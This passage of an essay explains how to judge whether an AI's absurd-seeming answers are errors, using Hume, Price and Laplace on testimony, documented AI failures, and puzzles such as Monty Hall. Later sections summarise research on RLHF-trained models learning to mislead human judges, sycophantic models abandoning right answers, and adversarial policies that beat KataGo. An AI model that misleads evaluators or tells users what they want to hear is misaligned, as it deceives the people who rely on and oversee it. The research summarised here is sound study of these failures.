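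On an open question, even an answer that is probably wrong may be the best one available. Suppose an AI suggests a bizarre diagnosis, and the formula puts the chance of error at 60%. The doctor thinks her own favorite diagnosis has a 15% chance of being right, and several others are even less likely. She shouldn't believe the AI's diagnosis, but at 40% it is still the most likely one, which matters if she can order only one test.

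### Improbable answers and absurd ones

One could skip the rates and argue more directly that what the AI says is extremely improbable and AI errors are much more probable, so this must be an error. This is a version of David Hume's eighteenth-century argument about miracles. In *Hume's Abject Failure*, Earman attacks Hume's argument at length and reprints his essay with some of the replies.

Hume held that the more unusual the thing a witness reports, the less the report should count. If someone claimed to have seen a dead man restored to life, Hume would ask whether it was more probable that this person was lying or deceived, or that the event had really happened, and would "always reject the greater miracle". He also wrote that the Indian prince who refused to believe the first accounts of frost had reasoned justly and naturally required very strong testimony. But the prince was wrong,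 because a true report of water turning hard seems absurd to someone who has only known a hot climate.

Richard Price thought that Hume's rule would also reject true reports. Stigler (2018), in *Richard Price, the First Bayesian*, finds that Price wrote roughly half of the essay by Thomas Bayes from which the theorem comes, and that he did this work to refute Hume on miracles. Price imagines a newspaper that is right about only two stories in three. It prints nine unusual items, such as a person living into his hundredth year, a man killed by lightning, or a woman giving birth to triplets. Each of these events is much rarer than a false newspaper story. If that were a reason to reject the stories, you would reject all nine, although six are true.

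He supports this with the example of a lottery. Before the draw, the odds against any particular result are enormous, yet an ordinary report is enough to convince us of it. We can see why with round numbers. A newspaper reports the winning number in a lottery with a million tickets, and is right 99% of the time. Today it prints 482,917. That number had a one-in-a-million chance of winning, while the paper makes a mistake one day in a hundred, so a mistake might seem ten thousand times more likely.

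But to be wrong here, the paper would have to misprint the winning number as 482,917. If its misprints are spread evenly over the 999,999 losing numbers, the chance that 482,917 loses and the paper prints it anyway is about one in 100 million. The chance that 482,917 wins and the paper correctly prints it is just under one in a million. The correct report is 99 times as likely as the false one, so the printed number is 99% likely to be right. Hume's maxim can survive this example if he compares the probability of the event with the probability of this particular false report, rather than with how often newspapers are wrong in general.

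Every number the paper could print, right or wrong, "had only a one-in-a-million chance beforehand," so h and f in the formula are both 1, and the improbability is no evidence of a mistake. Much of what an AI says is improbable in this harmless way. If you ask it to multiply two seven-digit numbers, you could hardly guess the answer in advance, but you don't find it absurd. McGrew (2025), in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, claims more generally that when an outcome is improbable only because it is so specific, as in a fair lottery, reporting it does not lower a witness's credibility.

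Other improbable reports do lower it, and the mathematician Laplace gave the classic example in 1814. An urn holds 999 black balls and one white ball. Somebody draws a ball, and a witness who tells the truth nine times out of ten says it is white. Over 10,000 draws, the white ball comes up about 10 times, and the witness correctly says "white" on 9 of them. The other 9,990 draws are black, and he falsely says "white" on 999 of them. So when he says "white", he is right 9 times out of 1,008, or less than 1% of the time.

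In both the lottery and the urn, a reliable witness reports an improbable event, but a false report about the lottery could name any of a huge number of tickets, while a false report about a black ball can only be "white". The witness says "white" in 999 of his 1,000 false statements but only 9 of his 9,000 true ones. If you treat the word "white" as the alarm, h is 0.999 and f is 0.001, so the ratio is 999. Overruling someone who is right 90% of the time takes a ratio of only more than 9.

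A $450 share of a $215 bill is closer to the white ball than to the lottery number, because only an incorrect share can be larger than the total. The diner might have misread the bill, though, so a correct calculation could also have produced $450. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely an error is to produce that figure than a correct calculation is, not on how improbable a $450 dinner was in advance.

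Price missed this difference. He claimed that if a witness is wrong once in ten times and has no motive to deceive, whatever he reports has a 9 in 10 chance of being true, even if he reports that the one black ball was drawn from among 99 white ones. By the formula, that report has a 1 in 12 chance of being true if the witness is as likely to mistake a white ball for black as a black ball for white. Earman concludes that Price was wrong to think that an event's improbability never by itself weakens honest testimony.

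Price's claim is correct on one reading, though. He says that if a kind of evidence has proved true two times in three in cases where the odds against the event were great, it is true in such cases two times in three, which he admits is so plainly true as to be trifling. A witness's report of a rare ball makes it 90% likely that the ball was rare if he is right nine times out of ten when he reports a rare ball, but not if he is right nine times out of ten over all the balls he sees. Saying that an AI is "right 98% of the time" has the same ambiguity. If the figure covers all its answers of some kind, it doesn't follow that the AI is right 98% of the time when it says something that sounds crazy.

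Price also noticed that people are reasonably suspicious of some reported lottery results. They believe at once that number 1500 was drawn first, but hesitate over number 1, although the two are equally likely. They would hardly believe a man who claimed to have heard his age, the day of the month and the date of the year drawn together. Price thought this was because people are tempted to make such stories up. Laplace put figures on the effect. A witness who tells the truth nine times out of ten reports that number 79 has come out of an urn of 1,000. If he has no reason to prefer one false number to another, the report is 90% likely to be true. If he has a stake in 79 and would name it one time in nine when he lies, it is 7.5% likely to be true. The draw is equally improbable in both cases, but in the second he is much more likely to name 79 when he lies.

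An AI might also give some wrong answers more often than others for reasons unrelated to temptation. If a system sometimes mistakes the table number on a receipt for the price, then at table 12 a share of $12 deserves more suspicion than a share of $43.17, even though $12 doesn't look strange. Finding out which mistakes AI systems make takes evidence, which no formula can supply.

Price accepted that some reports deserve resistance because of their content. He said that people tend to confuse improbable events with those that appear impossible. If he heard that someone had been in one place when he believed that person was in another, he would not accept the report until he had more reason to believe it than to think himself right. A user is in the same situation when an AI's answer seems absurd. Price added that appearances of impossibility can mislead. He wrote that an ordinary person would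 think it impossible to set spirits alight by touching them with ice, but the evidence of the senses would at once convince him that he was wrong.

### Using your own record

Price's trifling truth is useful to someone who can't find out r, h and f. If she knows how often the answers that seemed absurd to her turned out to be wrong, she already has the quantity the formula is meant to give. She could keep a record by writing down each answer that strikes her as absurd before she checks it, and adding later whether it was right.

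Suppose that she has 40 such entries and that 30 of the answers proved wrong. Her best estimate of the error rate is 75%, but with only 40 cases, the true rate could be higher or lower. A common way to allow for this is the Wilson score interval, which *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses for the hit and false-alarm rates of people trying to tell AI from humans. For 30 out of 40, the 95% interval runs from about 60% to 86%. Even the low end is above one half, so if nothing has changed, she has good reason to think that the next absurd-seeming answer is probably wrong. With 3 wrong answers out of 4, the estimate would also be 75%, but the interval would run from about 30% to 95%, which is too wide to be much use.

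The record is only as reliable as the checks behind it. If she counts an answer as wrong because she reworked the problem and still disagreed, she is grading the AI by her own reasoning, like Elga's racegoer who never hears the official results. Asking the same AI to reconsider is also a weak check. She needs the receipt from the till, a calculator, a reference book, or an expert who doesn't know what she thinks.

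The answers she never checks leave a more serious gap in her record. Suppose that 60 answers seemed absurd to her, and that she checked 40, found 30 of them wrong, and dismissed the other 20 unchecked. The true share of wrong answers is 83% (50 out of 60) if all 20 were wrong, and 50% if all 20 were right. The 20 were probably the ones that looked silliest, but she can't count them as wrong for that reason, because the record is meant to test whether answers that look absurd are wrong. Someone who never checks will never learn that an answer she dismissed was right, so she will remember having caught a mistake every time.

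She also has to keep different kinds of question apart. If the diner who asked about 10,000 bills and 10,000 puzzles recorded them all in one notebook, it would contain 3,105 absurd-seeming answers, of which 160 were wrong. Anyone who relied on that error rate of about 5% would accept that her share of a $215 bill was $450. Earman raises the same difficulty about witnesses to miracles. Religious enthusiasts in general may often have been deceived, but those who think that faith shouldn't rest on miracles, and who are determined to keep false ones out of the canon, may rarely be. Narrower categories fit the case better but contain fewer entries, so a user who sorts her 40 answers into ten kinds of question is back to samples of four.

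The record of absurd answers gives her one combined figure. To know h and f separately, she also has to check answers that seemed normal, preferably chosen at random. Otherwise she can't tell how many errors she missed or how many right answers she read without any alarm. False alarms are especially hard to measure when they are rare. Suppose she has checked 200 right answers about bills and none of them seemed absurd. Her measured f is zero, and the formula then implies that every absurd-seeming answer is wrong. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* gives adjusted rates that add a half to the count and 1 to the total, which would make her false-alarm rate about 0.25%. With r = 0.98 and h = 0.5, an absurd-seeming answer would then be wrong about 80% of the time. But the Wilson interval for 0 out of 200 goes up to almost 2%, and at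 that rate the answer would be wrong only 35% of the time, so 200 right answers without a false alarm are too few to settle whether she should dismiss the next absurd-seeming one.

A run of absurd answers may also be evidence that the AI is less reliable than the user thought. McGrew, in *Tall Tales and Testimony to the Miraculous*, discusses Henry, a man who tells one story after another about meeting celebrities. Each story is unlikely, but her analysis finds that Henry loses his credibility because he tells several stories about events that would have had to happen independently of one another. Suppose a user thinks there is a 90% chance that the AI is 99.9% reliable on some topic and a 10% chance that it is only 90% reliable, and that half of its wrong answers and 1% of its right ones seem absurd to her. After one absurd-seeming answer, the chance that the AI is the less reliable one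 rises to about 38%. After three in a row it is about 95%, provided that the answers are independent and that she is right about how often right and wrong answers seem absurd to her. The second condition matters because she would have the same experience if the AI were excellent and the subject were one where right answers often look absurd to her.

The 75% in her notebook also applies only to the model she was using at the time. Suppose that model was 95% reliable on these questions. If three in four of its absurd-seeming answers were wrong, a wrong answer was 57 times as likely as a right one to seem absurd to her. If the next version is 99% reliable and that ratio stays the same, only about 37% of its absurd-seeming answers will be wrong, rather than the 75% she recorded. The ratio may also change. If the developer has mainly fixed the glaring mistakes, a smaller share of the remaining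 ones will seem absurd to her, and the true figure will be below 37%.

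## What an AI's absurd answers are a sign of

A friend who puts each share of a $215 bill at $450 is probably joking or drunk, or has made a slip and not checked the result against the total. An AI system can't be drunk and seldom jokes unprompted, so the personal knowledge that helps a diner judge an earnest friend's answer is of little use here. An AI's absurd answers have other causes, which affect how often a wrong answer will look wrong to the user and whether one ridiculous answer is a reason to distrust the next.

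### Where absurd answers come from

Sometimes the system answers a different question from the one the user meant. The assistants that recommended walking to the car wash in February 2026 worked out how best to cover 50 meters but ignored the purpose of the trip, which was to wash the car. Wu and colleagues argue that the models had the relevant knowledge. Models that had failed could often supply the missing fact when the team asked again without the misleading task. Some of the team's questions are as silly as the one about the car wash, such as how to refuel a battery-electric car at a petrol station, or how many umbrellas to buy today to prevent yesterday's rain. The models failed more often when a question contained more irrelevant numbers.

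In some replies, the model pointed out the impossibility and then gave the plan anyway. GLM-5.1 did this on 44% of the questions and GPT-5.5 on about 22%. Christensen infers from a friend's answer of $450 that the friend probably skipped the check against the total, but an AI's reply can contain both the check and an answer that fails it. The user can still rely on the check, but can't conclude from an absurd answer that the AI skipped it.

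Another cause is out-of-date information. In January 2026 US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. A little before 9 a.m. Eastern time, *Wired* asked the free versions of several chatbots why this had happened, according to Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." It blamed the user's "confusion" on things like sensational headlines and social media misinformation, according to Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*. Perplexity, a search service that advertises real-time answers, also got the news wrong, but Claude and Google's chatbot did not.

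*Wired* called ChatGPT's denial that the United States had just seized a foreign president expected behavior, since that version's training data ended in September 2024. The Columbia Journalism Review objects that the cutoff can't be the whole explanation. If it were, the answers would have been consistently out of date, and the Tow Center, a journalism research institute at Columbia University, found that they weren't. ChatGPT can search the web, so its answer about this morning's news depends partly on whether it runs a search. The denial looked absurd to anyone who had read a newspaper, but someone who hadn't may have thought the true answer sounded made up.

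A search can also find a bad source. In May 2024 the AI summaries above Google's search results recommended gluing cheese to pizza and eating at least one small rock a day. Sarkar's *Gluing Pizza, Eating Rocks, and Counting Rs in Strawberry* (2025) traces the first tip to a joke on Reddit and the second to an article in *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper. In February 2026 a technology reporter published a blog post claiming to be the world's best hot-dog-eating tech reporter, based on an event that never took place. Within 24 hours, leading chatbots were repeating the claim and citing his post, according to The News International's *You can easily trick AI into spreading lies, experts warn*.

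Chatbots don't always treat false stories this way. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026), the American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, to ask chatbots questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. In the same month, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported that several models had given it misinformation about fake content and false claims, in some cases after it had published articles about them.

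Sometimes an AI's absurd answer has no source. In 2023 Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer with some thirty years in practice, asked ChatGPT for precedents to support a passenger's claim against the airline Avianca. His firm filed a brief citing court decisions that did not exist. When he asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, it said yes. Judge Kevin Castel fined the lawyers $5,000 and described the legal analysis in one of the invented opinions, which Schwartz had taken for usable research, as gibberish.

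Finally, a system can get an easy step wrong. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) tested the leading models of January 2025 on a set of questions. In one, someone who can't find a spoon stirs his coffee with a pen, which is a bad idea because "it" gets full of ink. Most of the models gave the wrong answer when asked what "it" was, which is the coffee.

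The same study's team also took fifteen tests that models had nearly mastered and inspected every question that at least one model had apparently failed. On most of the tests, more than half of the apparent failures came from a wrong answer key or a badly written question. In one arithmetic problem, you are given 14 bags of cookies and some other numbers, and have to work out how many bags you have. The key gave 2, the number of cookies in each bag, so an examiner who trusted it would have taken the correct answer, 14, for a childish mistake.

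Users can misread answers in a similar way. In July 2024 chatbots became notorious for claiming that 9.11 is higher than 9.9. This is false for decimals but true for software versions, where 9.11 comes after 9.9. Sarkar notes that chatbots sometimes make the mistake even when the context is spelled out, so reading the numbers as versions doesn't excuse every case. But a user who asks which release of a program is newer and reads the reply as arithmetic will see an error where there is none.

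The AI may also have evidence that the user lacks, or have followed reasoning that she hasn't. In that case, her impression that the answer is wrong is mistaken. If the AI says her share of a bill is $450, it may have misread a photograph of the receipt, made an arithmetic error, or counted a second page that she never turned over.

### Easy for people, hard for AI

People can often guess where a friend will go wrong, because they find the same things difficult. The best-known test of whether this works for language models is in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024). The team tested 32 models from three families, released between 2020 and 2023, on addition, anagrams, geography, science, and practical jobs such as rearranging a schedule. They asked people how hard the questions were and scored each one by the percentage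 of people expected to fail it. They also worded each question in 15 different ways.

Models failed more often on questions that people expected to be hard, so human expectations were of some use in predicting errors, but errors did not become improbable at any level of difficulty. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 mostly on questions of medium and high difficulty, with no clear improvement on easy ones. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model that can add 50-digit numbers but fails when someone types "Add 3913 and 92", although it may succeed if they type the same sum with a plus sign.

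They also found a change in the way models fail. Earlier models often produced output that nobody could mistake for an answer. Later models more often gave a plausible wrong answer, and GPT-4 hardly ever avoided a question. In a second study, people judged whether models' outputs were correct. They accepted few wrong answers on easy additions and on a wider range of anagrams, where checking is simple. On other questions they often accepted wrong answers, even when they could tell the question was hard. An answer can't have seemed absurd to someone who accepted it as correct, so the hit rate on those questions was low.

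These results are dated in one respect, because the study left out models that reason at length before answering or pass work to other tools, and many current systems do both. Newer measurements show that models have improved a great deal, but the mismatch with human difficulty remains.

The widest gap is in vision. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *An Exam for Active Observers*, made 85 picture puzzles that people can't solve at a glance but can solve by looking around for a few seconds. In one, the solver counts the separate patches of grassland in an aerial photograph, and in another, the solver follows a tangled rope from one end to the other. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best of the six models, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5, which led most rankings for reasoning and coding, solved 3.5%. Agents that could write and run their own image-analysis code solved between 24.7%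 and 50.6%, but they often failed to notice when the code had gone wrong.

Zhang and colleagues designed their puzzles to be hard to summarize in words, and reading the total on a receipt is a much simpler task. Their figures are therefore weak evidence of how often an AI misreads a bill. But they do make a misread picture a more plausible explanation for a strange answer from an AI than for one from a friend with normal eyesight.

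Models can miss word puzzles that most people solve and solve others that people get wrong. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) tested finding words that fit spelling rules. More than 80% of people found words such as "data" and "papa", which the models missed more than 92% of the time. *The Shared Word* (2026) reports that, in a set of 200 Dutch puzzles, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 for which all three human judgments were wrong. A manual inspection of those 43 found no single reason for its success. Models still tended to do better on the puzzles that more people solved.

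Other work finds no reliable connection between what is hard for people and what is hard for AI. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) pools results on AI systems that grade pupils' short written answers. The models did not reliably do worst on the questions that human graders often disagree about, and they could struggle with answers that people graded without difficulty.

### Confident errors

Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, tested whether AI systems give any sign that they find a problem hard, as a person might. He wrote sixty graduate-level economics problems, each with one verifiable answer, and made a second version of each by adding a passage that looked relevant but wasn't. The passage was typically 37 words long and didn't change the correct answer. Thirty-eight models answered each version five times with a request for an explanation and five times without, giving about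 45,000 scored responses.

The models got 58.7% of the original problems right, and the strongest got 83.4% right. The irrelevant passage lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points. Thirty-seven of the 38 models did worse with it, and the other's tiny gain was within the margin of error. Accuracy fell most on the problems the models rated as easy. On average, they rated the altered problems as easier than the originals, even though they got more of them wrong.

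The explanations were little help in spotting wrong answers either. When Akimitsu asked for one, the answer followed from the reasoning in about 86% of the replies to the original problems and 85% of the replies to the altered ones. A user who checked only whether the argument was consistent would have noticed almost no difference. The study is a single-author preprint, and another AI model graded the replies, though a second AI judge regraded a sample and agreed with the first on 97.6% of it.

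What a user learns by asking again after an absurd answer depends on the system. Akimitsu found that models without a reasoning mode tended to repeat the same wrong answer, while reasoning models varied their answers. *Beyond accuracy*, a study of twelve models as tools for medical assessment, ran each model three times. Several made no errors on the runs they completed but failed entirely on another run. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025), GPT-5 followed instructions about the number of words 96% of the time, but its score fell to 88% when it had to succeed on every one of a set of slightly different versions of the same prompt. The smaller model Qwen3-32B fell from 83.1% to 40%.

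If an AI changes its answer from $450 to $43 when asked again, the user learns that at least one answer was wrong, and she can check the bill to see which. If it repeats $450, she learns less than she would from a friend who rechecked the sum, because the same fault may have produced both answers. Consulting a different AI helps only if it makes different mistakes. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found near-perfect scores overall, with the remaining errors concentrated in questions that required reasoning about probabilities or touched on changing scientific knowledge. On the hardest questions, models from different families gave the same wrong answers.

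### What viral mistakes show

Most people know about absurd AI answers from the ones that spread online. Sarkar argues that these "stupid" answers are, in a sense, correct. Someone who asks how many rocks to eat already knows the answer is none. She asks because she has heard about the funny answer and wants to see it, share it or comment on it, so a sensible answer would disappoint her. Sarkar calls an answer that serves this purpose "discursively correct", while admitting that it is incorrect on the surface.

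Sarkar argues that the joke needs an imaginary victim. Everyone who shares the screenshot knows better than to eat rocks, but they all picture a naive user who might believe the advice. He compares this to theater, where the audience agrees to treat the events on stage as real. He thinks the naive user is partly a version of ourselves that we are afraid of being in another situation.

Sarkar considers three common excuses for the answers and thinks that none of them makes the answers correct. The first is that language models process text in chunks called tokens, which are often longer than a letter, so it is meaningless to ask them how many Rs there are in "strawberry". The second is that the answer would be true in another context, like the software versions, and the third is that the source was at fault. All three assume that the user wanted a true answer, and Sarkar complains that they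 shift the fault to her for asking the wrong thing or asking in the wrong way. They are still useful as explanations, and lead him to distinguish procedural stupidity, such as miscounting letters, from contextual stupidity, such as taking satire for medical advice.

Sarkar doesn't think viral mistakes are good evidence of how AI fails people who need its help. He asks researchers to stop using them to motivate their work, because they take attention from real harms and make serious failures look frivolous. He prefers systematic methods such as red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. He also worries that people use jokes about these mistakes to dismiss concerns about AI altogether, reasoning that something that can't spell "strawberry" will never take anyone's job.

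Sarkar's argument is persuasive about selection. People circulate the funniest failures out of a vast number of answers, so a user can't learn from the screenshots how often an AI is wrong or how often its errors look absurd to her. Google wrote that before the screenshots went viral, practically nobody had asked how many rocks to eat. But some viral questions are examples of a more general problem. Wu and colleagues began with the car wash question and found that the same kind of distraction misled twelve models, including the strongest they tried. Sarkar also says he is writing about the jokes of 2024, and he leaves aside subtler cases, where an answer is funny to some people and misleading to others. His argument applies even less to the user with the photographed receipt, because she actually wants to know what she owes.

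### One blunder and the next question

A person who makes an absurd mistake is often in a bad state generally. Suppose that your friend is drunk or ill on one evening in a hundred. On those evenings she gets only half of her sums right and gives an absurd answer to one in ten. On all other evenings she gets 98% right and gives an absurd answer to only one in 10,000. Over 10,000 evenings with one sum each, she would give about ten absurd answers on the 100 bad evenings and about one on the 9,900 good ones. So when she gives an absurd answer like $450, there is about a 91% chance that this is a bad evening, and the chance that she gets her next sum right falls from over 97% to about 54%. The answer is also a reason not to let her drive, since being drunk or ill would probably affect her driving too.

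Suppose that an AI also gets 98% of its answers right, but its errors have no common cause like drink. After its absurd answer about the bill, the chance that its next answer is right is still 98%. It may get the share wrong and, a minute later, correctly explain the tax on it.

Real systems lie somewhere between these two cases, because their errors cluster by type of question. GPT-5.5 scored zero on 11 of the 17 kinds of picture puzzle, so after it fails once at following a rope, it would be foolish to trust it with another puzzle of that kind. Out-of-date information also spoils answers about every recent event, at least when the system doesn't search. The user should lower her trust only in answers that the same fault would affect. To do that she has to guess what the fault is, and the evidence on difficulty counts against the obvious guess, that a system which fails at something easy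 will fail at anything harder.

KataGo, a free program that plays Go well above the level of the best human professionals, is an extreme example. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues built an opponent that beat it in more than 97% of games. The opponent played badly enough that human amateurs could beat it, but it won by leading KataGo into serious blunders. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong amateur player, then learned to do the same and won 14 games out of 15 without a computer's help during play. He said that a human would easily have spotted the danger that the program missed.

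KataGo's developers responded by training it on positions of this kind. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng, Pelrine and colleagues tested that defense, repeated training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some defenses protected the program against the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers, and most of the reliable attacks were variations on the original trick.

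A novice who watched one of these games and thought that KataGo had blundered would have been right, even though she could never have beaten it in an ordinary game. But she would have been badly wrong to conclude that it was a weak player. The games don't show how often KataGo makes such blunders in ordinary play, because the attackers were searching for them. Similar programs also play moves that only look like blunders. The most famous is AlphaGo's surprise move in a game it won against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

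### What training on approval removes

Developers influence which errors users see. After a language model has learned from large amounts of text, its developers usually train it further on human judgments. People compare or rate its answers, and the training makes the kinds of answer they prefer more likely. Raters can only reward what looks good to them, so they tend to mark down answers that seem absurd, whether those answers are true or false.

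Suppose a model answers 10,000 questions and gets 400 wrong. Raters find 200 of the wrong answers absurd, along with 100 of the right ones. Training on their judgments replaces 150 of the absurd-looking wrong answers, 100 with correct answers and 50 with plausible wrong ones. It also replaces 80 of the absurd-looking right answers with plausible wrong ones. The model now makes 380 errors, so it is barely more accurate than before. But only 70 of its answers look absurd, down from 300, and plausible errors have risen from 200 to 330. The hit rate, which is the share of errors that look absurd, has dropped from 50% to about 13%.

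| Out of 10,000 answers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong and absurd-looking | 200 | 50 |
| Wrong and plausible | 200 | 330 |
| Right and absurd-looking | 100 | 20 |
| Right and plausible | 9,500 | 9,600 |

These numbers are invented, but there is experimental evidence for the first half of the story. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models on human approval, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They then gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether an answer was correct. The training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. People became more likely to accept a wrong answer, by about 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 points on programming problems.

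In a related study, Zhou and colleagues compared nine LLaMA and BLOOM models with versions that had received further training from the same starting point. The further-trained versions avoided questions much less often and gave wrong answers much more often. This isn't a clean test of training for human approval, because the six BLOOM models learned from examples of tasks rather than human ratings.

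It is harder to test whether approval training removes true answers for looking absurd, because the tester must know the answers are true when the raters do not. The closest evidence comes from research on sycophancy, models' tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with a user's mistaken belief over a correct one. The assistants they tested also often gave up right answers when a user merely questioned them. A user who objects to a true answer because she finds it absurd may therefore get a false one that she likes better.

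Newer research supports this. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), researchers trained several models to sound warmer and compared them with the originals on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medical questions. The originals had error rates of 4% to 35%, depending on the task. The warmer versions were on average 7.43 percentage points more likely to be wrong, with the largest increase, 8.6 points, on the medical questions. The researchers didn't train on users' ratings, so this is evidence about a quality people like, not about approval itself. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and later said a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might have contributed.

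Developers train on more than approval. In mathematics and programming, they can reward answers confirmed by a calculator, a proof checker or a set of tests, which favors true answers however odd they look. The distortion should therefore be weakest for questions like the restaurant bill, where anyone can check the result, and strongest where raters must judge an answer mostly by how it sounds. Users often have to judge answers to those questions the same way.

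## When the answer that seems absurd is right

Some true statements seem false to nearly everyone at first. When an AI makes one of them, the user wrongly takes it for an error, and the more common such statements are in a subject, the less she can learn from her impressions there. Grundmann mentions two that are simple enough to work through in full, one about a rope around the Earth and the other about a game show with three doors.

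### Twelve extra meters of rope

Suppose a rope is pulled tight around the equator, and you cut it, splice in another 12 meters, and raise it to the same height all the way round. According to Grundmann, people tend to think the gap between the rope and the ground would be very close to zero. The equator is about 40,000 km long, so the extra 12 meters lengthens the rope by only three parts in ten million. Yet the gap would be about 1.9 meters, high enough for most people to walk under without ducking.

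The proof needs only the rule that a circle's circumference is 2π times its radius. If the Earth's radius is R, the tight rope has length 2πR. Raising it by a gap g all the way around makes a circle of radius R + g, whose length is 2πR + 2πg, so the rope must be 2πg longer. The rope gained 12 meters, so g is 12/(2π), or about 1.91 meters. The result doesn't depend on R, so a rope around a football with 12 meters added would also sit about 1.9 meters from its surface.

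Anyone who distrusts the algebra can try a square field. If one rope runs along the edge of the field and a second forms a larger square around it, with a gap g on every side, each side of the second rope is longer by 2g. The whole rope is therefore longer by 8g, whatever the size of the field. Twelve extra meters give a gap of 1.5 meters.

People who feel that 1.9 meters must be wrong are right that the change is proportionally tiny. Twelve meters is about three ten-millionths of the equator's length, and 1.9 meters is the same fraction of the Earth's radius of about 6,400 km. But the question asks for a height in meters. Someone who got this answer from an AI might easily decide that it had confused its units, and that explanation would feel as convincing as the correct explanation for a $450 share of a $215 bill.

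### Three doors

In September 1990 Marilyn vos Savant, a columnist whom *Guinness* had listed for the highest IQ, answered a reader's question in *Parade* magazine about a game show with three closed doors. One door hides a car and the other two hide goats. You pick door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to show you a goat and asks whether you want to switch to door 2. Vos Savant said you should, because the car has a two-in-three chance of being behind door 2 and only a one-in-three chance of being behind door 1.

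To see why, suppose you play 300 games and always pick door 1, and the car is behind each door 100 times. When it is behind door 1, the host can open either of the others, so he opens door 3 in about 50 games. When it is behind door 2, he has to open door 3 in all 100 games, because he never reveals the car. When it is behind door 3, he opens door 2. So he opens door 3 in about 150 games, and in 100 of them the car is behind door 2.

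Vos Savant also wrote that if there were a million doors and the host opened every one except yours and number 777,777, you would switch "pretty fast".

*Behind Monty Hall's Doors* (Tierney, 1991) reported vos Savant's estimate that she had received 10,000 letters, most of them disagreeing with her and close to 1,000 signed with a PhD. Robert Sachs, a mathematics professor, told her that she "blew it" and asked her to confess her error. He argued that once the host has eliminated one door, each of the remaining two has a probability of 1/2. *Marilyn is tricked by a game show host* (Weiner) quotes her as saying that 92% of the letters from the general public and 65% of those from universities were against her.

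People who agree with a columnist seldom write in, so the letters probably overstate how many readers disagreed, though perhaps not by much. Grundmann cites research in which about 85% of people did not switch. The letter writers, at least, found the right answer truly absurd, since many of them were furious about it.

Tierney played the game at the dining table of Monty Hall, who had hosted the show that inspired the puzzle. He won the car in four of ten rounds when he stuck with his first choice, and in eight of ten when he switched. The sample was small, but tens of thousands of students had already tried the game and reached the same conclusion. Sachs wrote to vos Savant again to apologize, and vowed as penance to answer everyone who had written to scold him.

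Hall then reread the column and noticed that it didn't require the host to offer a switch every time. Hall started to offer one only when Tierney had picked the car, and won the next eight rounds. *Monty Hall Dilemma Revisited* sets out the assumptions behind the two-in-three figure. The host must always open a losing door that you didn't choose, and must choose at random when he has two such doors. The car must also be equally likely to be behind each door.

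The popular answer of one half is right if the host opens door 2 or door 3 at random, regardless of where the car is. Over the same 300 games, he opens door 3 in 150, and the car is behind each of the three doors in 50 of these. If you see a goat behind door 3, you are in one of the 100 games where the car is behind door 1 or door 2, so switching wins half the time. Sachs's argument works for this game, but he didn't notice that it differs slightly from the one vos Savant described. She conceded that her wording was ambiguous, but pointed out that her critics hadn't raised this and "never got beyond their first mistaken impression".

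Paul Erdős, one of the most prolific mathematicians of the twentieth century, reacted in much the same way. In *The Real-Life Adventures of a Decision Scientist*, his friend Vazsonyi (1999) recalls telling him the puzzle and its answer during a visit in 1995, expecting to move on. Erdős said, "No, that is impossible, it should make no difference." Vazsonyi showed him the decision tree he used with undergraduates, a diagram of each possible choice and its result, but Erdős wasn't convinced. An hour later Erdős came back, irritated that nobody would tell him the reason for the answer.

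Vazsonyi finally ran the game 100,000 times on his computer, and switching won about two thirds of the time. Erdős was reluctantly convinced, though he complained that he still didn't understand why switching was better. A few days later he telephoned to say that the mathematician Ron Graham had explained it to him, but Vazsonyi couldn't follow Graham's explanation.

The story depends on one man's memory, but it illustrates well Grundmann's point that a person can accept an answer that still seems false. The simulation changed what Erdős believed, and Graham's explanation later removed his puzzlement. In a shorter account, *Erdos, Cars and Goats, and Bayes' Theorem*, Vazsonyi wonders why people get so upset. He observes that if you tell people a right triangle with sides of 3 and 4 feet has a hypotenuse of 5, hardly anyone knows the proof and nobody minds. This is probably because people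 have a prior impression about two closed doors but none about the hypotenuse.

### When a sense of the obvious can be trusted

Daniel Kahneman became known for showing how often intuition fails, and Gary Klein for studying firefighters and others whose intuition works remarkably well. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the two psychologists tried to find out where they disagreed. They ended up agreeing that skilled intuition requires a situation with regular cues to what is going on and enough opportunity to learn those cues. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that this learning requires immediate and accurate feedback, which experience can provide only if the task is predictable.

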